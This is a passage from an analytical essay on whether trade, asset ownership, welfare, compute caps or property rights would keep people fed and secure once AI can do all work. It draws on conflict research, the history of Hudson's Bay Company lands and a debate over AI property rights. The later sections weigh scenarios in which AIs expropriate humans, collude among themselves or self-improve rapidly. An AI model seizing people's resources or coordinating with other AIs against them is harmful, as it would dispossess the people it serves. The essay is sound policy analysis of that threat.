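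This protects work that people haven't done yet, but not land, sunlight or existing power stations, which an AI could take whether or not anyone goes to work.

### Does trade keep countries at peace?

Salib and Goldstein support their theory with research on human conflict. The broadest study they cite is by the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett (1999), who studied which pairs of countries had disputes where one side threatened or used force between 1885 and 1992. They measured each pair's trade as a share of the economy of whichever country depended on it less. Pairs that traded more by this measure had fewer disputes, even after accounting for distance, alliances, democracy and relative power.

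Oneal and Russett also found fewer disputes when one country was much stronger than the other. This may not be reassuring for people facing a far stronger AI, because a weak country may avoid a dispute by giving in, and the study's data don't show what it gave up.

Studies like this also can't easily separate cause from effect, because countries that expect to fight each other tend to trade less. Two of the other studies Salib and Goldstein cite do this better.

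Saumitra Jha (2013) compared South Asian towns that had been medieval trading ports with other towns. Muslim merchants had connections in Indian Ocean shipping that Hindus couldn't easily replace, so each group had a reason to keep the other around. European powers later broke the Muslim merchants' hold on this trade. Two centuries later, between 1850 and 1950, the old ports were still only about one-fifth as prone to Hindu-Muslim riots as the other towns, and between 1950 and 1995 they were about half as prone. Jha thinks local institutions that grew up to support the trade kept the peace after the trade declined.

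Jha and Shayo (2019) ran an experiment before Israel's 2015 election. They gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. These voters became more likely than a comparison group to vote for parties that supported the peace process, and more aware of the economic risks of conflict.

The experiment gives good evidence that a stake in the economy can change people's minds. It is less useful for predicting an AI's behaviour, because an AI that was good at planning would already know what it could lose in a war. Jha's study is more relevant, but its lesson depends on each group having something the other couldn't copy or seize. If AI could do everything people do, people would have nothing like the merchants' shipping connections.

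Some studies link trade with conflict instead, though a review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider (1999), which Salib and Goldstein also cite, shows about twice as many linking it with peace. Barbieri's own study of 1870 to 1938 is in the minority. She found that moderate trade between two countries went with fewer disputes but very heavy dependence went with more, whether or not it was mutual. In 1913, Britain was Germany's largest export market, and the two countries were at war a year later.

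Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig (2008) studied conflicts from 1950 to 2000 and found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded a lot with other countries. A country with many other trading partners loses less by fighting one of them. An AI that could trade with other AIs would likewise lose less by fighting people.

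Wars between countries also differ from a takeover by AI in what the winner gets. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* points out that most of a country's value is in its infrastructure and its people, and that an invader would need time and effort to rebuild the infrastructure and win over the people. An AI that didn't need the people would lose much less by driving them out.

### From furs to farmland

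Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of North America. He writes that comparative advantage didn't guarantee Europeans would do better by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, because Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more than the land they lived on. The fur trade in what is now western Canada is a good test, because trade there came before settlement and lasted two centuries.

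In 1670, the English king gave the Hudson's Bay Company a trade monopoly and, on paper, ownership of all the land whose rivers drain into Hudson Bay, more than a third of present-day Canada. European hat makers wanted beaver fur, and Cree and other Indigenous hunters knew how to get it. The Company paid them in guns, kettles, cloth and tobacco, often on credit against furs they would bring in later, much like the advance payments in Thompson's model.

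For most of that time, the Company had little reason to take the land. It had at most a few hundred employees there in its first century, and they couldn't have replaced the hunters or beaten them in a war. Driving the hunters out would also have ended the supply of furs. Both conditions for peace in Salib and Goldstein's theory held, since war would have hurt the Company and trade was valuable.

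Then the land became worth more without the hunters. Fashion moved from beaver hats to silk ones in the first half of the nineteenth century, and settlers from the east wanted the prairie for farms. In 1869, the Hudson's Bay Company agreed to transfer its territorial claim to Canada for £300,000 and a twentieth of the fertile land. Neither side asked the people who lived there. The Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, resisted at Red River and won some concessions when Manitoba became a province in 1870.

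Between 1871 and 1877, Canada signed seven treaties covering most of the prairie. The government treated them as a surrender of the land, while many First Nations say their ancestors agreed only to share it. The first treaty set aside 160 acres for each Indigenous family of five. A year later, Canada began offering 160 acres to individual settlers for a $10 fee. The bison herds that fed the people of the plains had nearly disappeared by about 1880, and officials withheld food from hungry people to make them move to reserves.

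The Company had traded with Indigenous people for two hundred years, but the government and settlers who took over the land had never depended on that trade. Similarly, one AI might find people worth trading with, but that wouldn't stop another that wanted only their land, unless the first was willing and able to defend them.

Trade could also become a way of taking land. In 1803, President Jefferson wrote to William Henry Harrison, the governor of the Indiana Territory, that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans run up debts at government trading posts, because people who couldn't pay became willing to give up land instead. Each purchase could still have been voluntary and left the buyer better off at the time.

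## What besides trade could keep people fed and secure?

Defenders of the comparative advantage argument seldom rely on it alone. When critics press them, they add that people will own the machines, that governments will keep land and energy out of AI's reach, or that customers will always want some work done by a person. Any of these could protect people, but mostly for reasons unrelated to comparative advantage.

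### Living off what you own

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, but still make most people much richer. Barnett also wrote the Epoch AI essay on land and wages. The three now run Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate all work as soon as possible.

Barnett and colleagues expect people to live on investments, rent and welfare payments instead. They compare this to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. They estimate that if US output and tax revenue both rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay adults an average of more than $150,000 a year.

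Those payments would be roughly affordable, since they would take about 13% of the larger GDP, less than the federal government collects now. But payroll taxes, which raise about a third of federal revenue, would disappear along with wages, and Congress would have to replace them with taxes on capital.

This income depends on how much people own, not on comparative advantage, and many people own very little. The richest tenth of the world's people hold three-quarters of all wealth and the poorer half hold 2%, according to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reported that the top 1% of US households held 31.7% of the country's wealth in late 2025. The poorer half of US households hold 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share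 of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

Suppose wages fell to zero and all income went to owners in proportion to what they hold today, with no taxes. This table gives the average income in each group as a multiple of today's average (for the world or for the US):

| Group | Share of assets | If output grows 10 times | If output grows 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half of the world (all wealth) | 2% | 0.4 | 4 |
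| Poorer half of US households (company shares) | 1.1% | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Richest tenth of the world (all wealth) | 75% | 75 | 750 |

The poorer half of the world now earns less than a fifth of the world average, so tenfold growth would at least double their average income even if they earned no wages. This supports Barnett and colleagues' argument more than the ownership figures alone would. But the average includes people who own nothing, and Barnett and colleagues concede that those people might starve. They think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, but that doesn't reassure people elsewhere.

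Ownership also has an advantage over wages when land is scarce, because in Barnett's formula a constant share of world income is always enough to rent the same area of land. With two hectares per person, the average member of the poorer half could rent 0.8 hectares, four times the area needed to feed them.

The poorer half's share of wealth would have to hold steady, though. The fortunes of billionaires and centimillionaires have grown by about 8% a year since the 1990s, nearly twice as fast as the wealth of the poorer half. If total wealth grew at the faster rate, the poorer half's share would halve about every 19 years, and after about 38 years the 0.8 hectares would shrink to the 0.2 that feeds one person.

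Many people who live off farmland don't have secure rights to it. Only 35% of the world's land has documented ownership or use rights, according to FAO's *New global report highlights slow progress in expanding secure land tenure* (2026), and 1.1 billion adults think they will probably lose some of their land or housing within five years. The largest 10% of landholders operate 89% of farmland. States legally own more than 64% of all land, so in much of the world governments would decide who received the rent.

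Governments could spread ownership of AI companies more widely. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the American public a 50% stake in AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund (Hale, 2026, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*). In July, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a survey that found wide support for the idea. If AI shares are as concentrated as other shares, giving every American an equal claim on the fund would raise the poorer half's stake from about 1% to about 26%.

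A national fund would do nothing for people in other countries. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would end poor countries' main way of catching up, which is importing capital and know-how that make their workers more productive. He thinks a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

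Barnett and colleagues expect voters to insist on sharing the wealth. Social spending in developed countries has risen from single digits to between 15% and 35% of GDP over the past century. They argue that the rich would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they controlled politics.

The evidence that redistribution could keep people fed and secure is mixed. The World Inequality Lab finds that taxes and transfers cut income gaps by more than 30% in Europe and North America, but also that tax rates fall sharply for billionaires. Governments also built their welfare states when they depended on workers to run the economy and pay taxes. In Qatar, migrants do most of the work, but citizens control the army, courts and gas fields, and can send migrants home. People would need similar control over AI.

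### Keeping land and energy for people

In the 2026 introduction on Noahpinion, Noah Smith calls for laws that keep AI from taking the land and energy people need, though "perhaps not the hard cap that Bernie Sanders is advocating".

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would make companies stop building and upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws to review AI products before release, prevent job losses, share the industry's wealth and keep electricity bills from rising. The bill sets no numerical cap, but its ban would cover any site that develops or runs AI at scale, and other sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips use. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* described the House version as unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

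Local voters have been more willing to act. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that on 3 November they sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. They passed five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, among other limits, and defeated 13 measures that favoured data centres. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Voters worried about water, electricity, land and noise, which are mostly the shared resources in Smith's argument.

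These votes support his view that people won't quietly let AI outbid them for necessities. They do much less to limit the total amount of AI, because a company that can't build in Sunbury, Ohio, can build somewhere else. Under a national ban, companies could likewise build in other countries. Sanders proposes forbidding exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, but that wouldn't stop a country that made its own chips.

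### What a cap does to wages and output

A legal cap on compute could restore the AI-only limit that Smith's argument depends on. Suppose a gigaflop costs $50 to make and run, and the law stops construction while there are still unfilled uses worth $2,000 per gigaflop. Replacing Smith's doctor for an hour would then cost $400 in compute, compared with $10 without the cap. She would keep her $200 appointments, in this case because of comparative advantage.

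The protection costs society $1,950 for each gigaflop the law prevents, because that gigaflop would have done $2,000 of work for $50. A looser cap would cost less, but it would also protect her less, because the value of the work left undone makes her hard to replace.

In Restrepo's model, a cap on compute wouldn't raise wages, because his economy never runs short of good uses for compute. In the bread and wine example, pay is 5/7 of a unit with either 1,000 or 2,000 units of compute. A cap below 20 units would cut pay to half a unit, because AI would then make only bread, and people would have to make the rest of the bread and all the wine.

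So a cap helps workers only if the best uses of compute run out, or if something else, such as land, is in fixed supply. Barnett's formula covers the second case. The table assumes that capital grows in step with the number of human and AI workers, and that a year's wage initially rents twelve hectares:

| Growth the law allows | Output | Wage in goods | Land a year's wage rents |
|---|---|---|---|
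| 10 times | 7.9 times | 79% | 1.2 hectares |
| 60 times | 40 times | 66% | 0.2 hectares |
| 1,000,000 times | 251,000 times | 25% | 0.12 square metres |

Limiting expansion to 60 times would leave a worker just able to rent the 2,000 square metres of land needed to feed one person. It would also give up more than 99.9% of the output the economy could reach with a millionfold expansion.

There are much cheaper ways to keep people fed in this model. A tax of 1% of output, shared equally, would let each person rent the same 2,000 square metres whatever the size of the economy. Governments could instead reserve the world's cropland, about 12% of all land, for food. Taking it away from the AI economy would lower output by roughly 1.3%. The actual loss would be somewhat higher, because the formula treats deserts and wheat fields as equally useful.

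Smith's milder proposal, to protect the land and energy people need, therefore looks better than a cap on AI if the goal is only to keep people alive. But people would then depend entirely on the law, because their work might no longer be worth much. A strict cap would keep governments and companies dependent on human workers, which might give people more power to defend the cap. That seems to be the best argument for accepting the large loss a cap would cause.

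A limit on buildings or megawatts would also restrict AI less over time, because better chips and algorithms get more work out of the same electricity. Sanders's bill covers upgrades and new construction, but operators could run more efficient models in existing buildings without upgrading them. Lawmakers would have to keep tightening the limit to hold the amount of AI work constant.

### Work that people want from people

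Computers have played better chess than any human for about twenty years, but spectators still watch human players because they care that a person found the moves. Someone who buys a handmade table may feel the same way, and a dying patient may want company from somebody who can feel sorrow, even if a machine could say all the right things.

These workers have an absolute advantage, like the athletes and bartenders that Brynjolfsson and McAfee mention, because a machine can't supply a person's involvement at any price. So this protection doesn't depend on comparative advantage either.

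How long demand for human work lasts depends on how strongly people prefer it. Patients who like seeing a human doctor might change their minds if AI missed half as many cancers. Tastes could also shift, and audiences might come to admire music because a machine composed it.

Some people object to automation on moral grounds, and that objection may be more durable. They believe a person should decide whether to imprison someone or fire a weapon, whatever the customer prefers. If their reason is that people make fewer mistakes, the objection will lapse once AI makes fewer still. If they think the defendant is owed a decision by someone who can be held responsible, greater accuracy wouldn't change their view. But the United States has only tens of thousands of judges in a workforce of about 170 million, so society would need to extend that principle to a great many jobs for it to support most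 workers.

Human work could still pay very well in a rich society if people wanted to buy it. Suppose workers receive 60% of income today, and people in the future spend only 5% of their income on human work. If output grew twelvefold and people received all the income from it, that 5% would be worth as much in goods as the 60% is now.

An AI buyer may have no reason to prefer human work. Salib and Goldstein's prime-number AI would gain nothing from knowing that a human had repaired its servers, and it would have no moral reason to use a human judge in a dispute with another AI. An AI trained on human writing might pick up a taste for human work, but people would then be relying on the AI's values. If AIs without that taste received 99% of income, and people spent 5% of the rest on human work, that spending would be 0.05% of output. Output would have to reach 1,200 times its current level,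 instead of 12 times, to pay workers what they earn now.

Human customers also need money from somewhere. Suppose people receive an income *R* from the AI economy, through rent, dividends or welfare, and spend a fraction *m* of all their income on one another's work. Their total earnings from that work are then

*R × m / (1 − m)*

If *R* is $10,000 a person and *m* is 5%, people earn about $526 each by working for one another. If *m* is 50%, they earn another $10,000. But if *R* is zero, they earn nothing this way for any *m* below one, because the money they spend on machine-made food leaves the human economy and none comes back. People could still farm, cook and perform for each other, but they would be in autarky and would need to have kept their land.

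A preference for human work can therefore spread income among people who own things and people who don't, but it can't replace the income from ownership.

### Who enforces property rights?

Dividends, reserved farmland and jobs that only people may do all depend on someone enforcing the rules. Economists usually take this enforcement for granted in their models, for example by assuming that a person owns a hectare of land or a hundred shares and then calculating what the owner will earn. In practice, that ownership is an entry in a government register or a company's database, and it has value because courts, and ultimately police and soldiers, will act on it.

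Those institutions have always needed people to staff them and people's work to fund them. Critics ask why AI or its owners would keep honouring claims held in people's names if AI supplied the labour, the tax revenue and the force. Tabarrok's point that people own AI doesn't answer this, since ownership of AI is another such claim. A reader of Dwarkesh's *Give AIs a stake in the future* adds that groups that lost their economic power have rarely kept their political power, citing the European aristocracy.

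Many European aristocrats kept their estates for generations after they lost control of their governments, so people can stay rich for some time without political power. But those aristocrats lived under governments run by other people, who had their own property to protect.

If AIs could vote, or lawmakers depended on them, a heavy land tax might be enough to dispossess human owners without anyone seizing their land. Someone who owned two hectares and lost more than 90% of the rent to tax could no longer afford to use the 2,000 square metres needed to feed one person, unless the government returned some of the revenue as welfare.

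### Would AIs need property rules among themselves?

The strongest reply to critics is that AIs would protect people's property in order to protect their own. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Filan describes a future in which AIs own themselves and do basically all the work, while people live off the land and companies they own and buy what AIs make. Assadi agrees that he has this future in mind.

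Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks property rights would keep protecting people. If a group of AIs took everything people owned, other AIs would worry that they were next. They would then work and invest less, so even the thieves could end up poorer. He compares people to Alaskans, whose state is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could strip Alaskans of their rights or beat them in a war, but he thinks Americans hold back mainly because doing so would destroy trust in property everywhere. When the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops after 1918, the Russian economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated within a few years.

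Salib and Goldstein's case for giving AIs contract rights assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour, but Assadi's argument would hold even if human work became worthless and people lived only on rent.

It also has an advantage for people who own little. AIs that seized everything people owned would end up worse off if the damage to trust shrank the economy by more than people's share of it. If people owned half of everything, the AIs would have to expect a lasting loss of more than 50% before they held back, but just over 1% would be enough if people owned 1%.

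That calculation assumes AIs couldn't rob people without frightening one another. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they could. A farmer who takes eggs from his own hens isn't considered a thief, and AIs could likewise respect each other's property while ignoring people's. They might also inspect one another's minds for honesty, or jointly build a third AI to enforce their agreements, and people couldn't safely take part in either arrangement.

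The same page describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions. Nobody could predict when the human residents would change those laws, but it would be strange to expect the laws to last.

Assadi doubts that AIs will trust each other so easily, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and whoever helped to build an enforcer could hide a back door in it. He also argues that large differences in ability don't usually lead to theft. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, and the man's property is still safe. But people run both businesses, under the same police and courts, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if only one side controlled the law.

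History seems to favour Assadi's critics. He argues that driving out the Cherokees in the 1830s hurt the United States, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers. But settlers kept buying and selling land under secure titles. The seizure didn't make them doubt their own deeds, because everyone could tell whether they belonged to the group being dispossessed.

Assadi accepts that a sharp line between AIs and people would be dangerous. He thinks AIs would be most likely to expropriate people if a powerful, separate AI society suddenly met human society, as Europeans met the Tasmanians around 1800. He expects AIs instead to enter the economy gradually, in organisations that mix them with people. His argument would fail if one AI became strong enough to need nobody else. In January 2026, he put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself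 without new chips, at 5 to 10%.

If that happens, people's safety may depend on how closely their property is tied to AIs' property. AIs could easily cancel a register that listed only human landowners. They would find it harder to cancel human claims in companies that people and AIs owned together, under contracts that AIs also relied on. But AIs would have years to separate those claims from their own if they wanted to, and could do so by buying people out.
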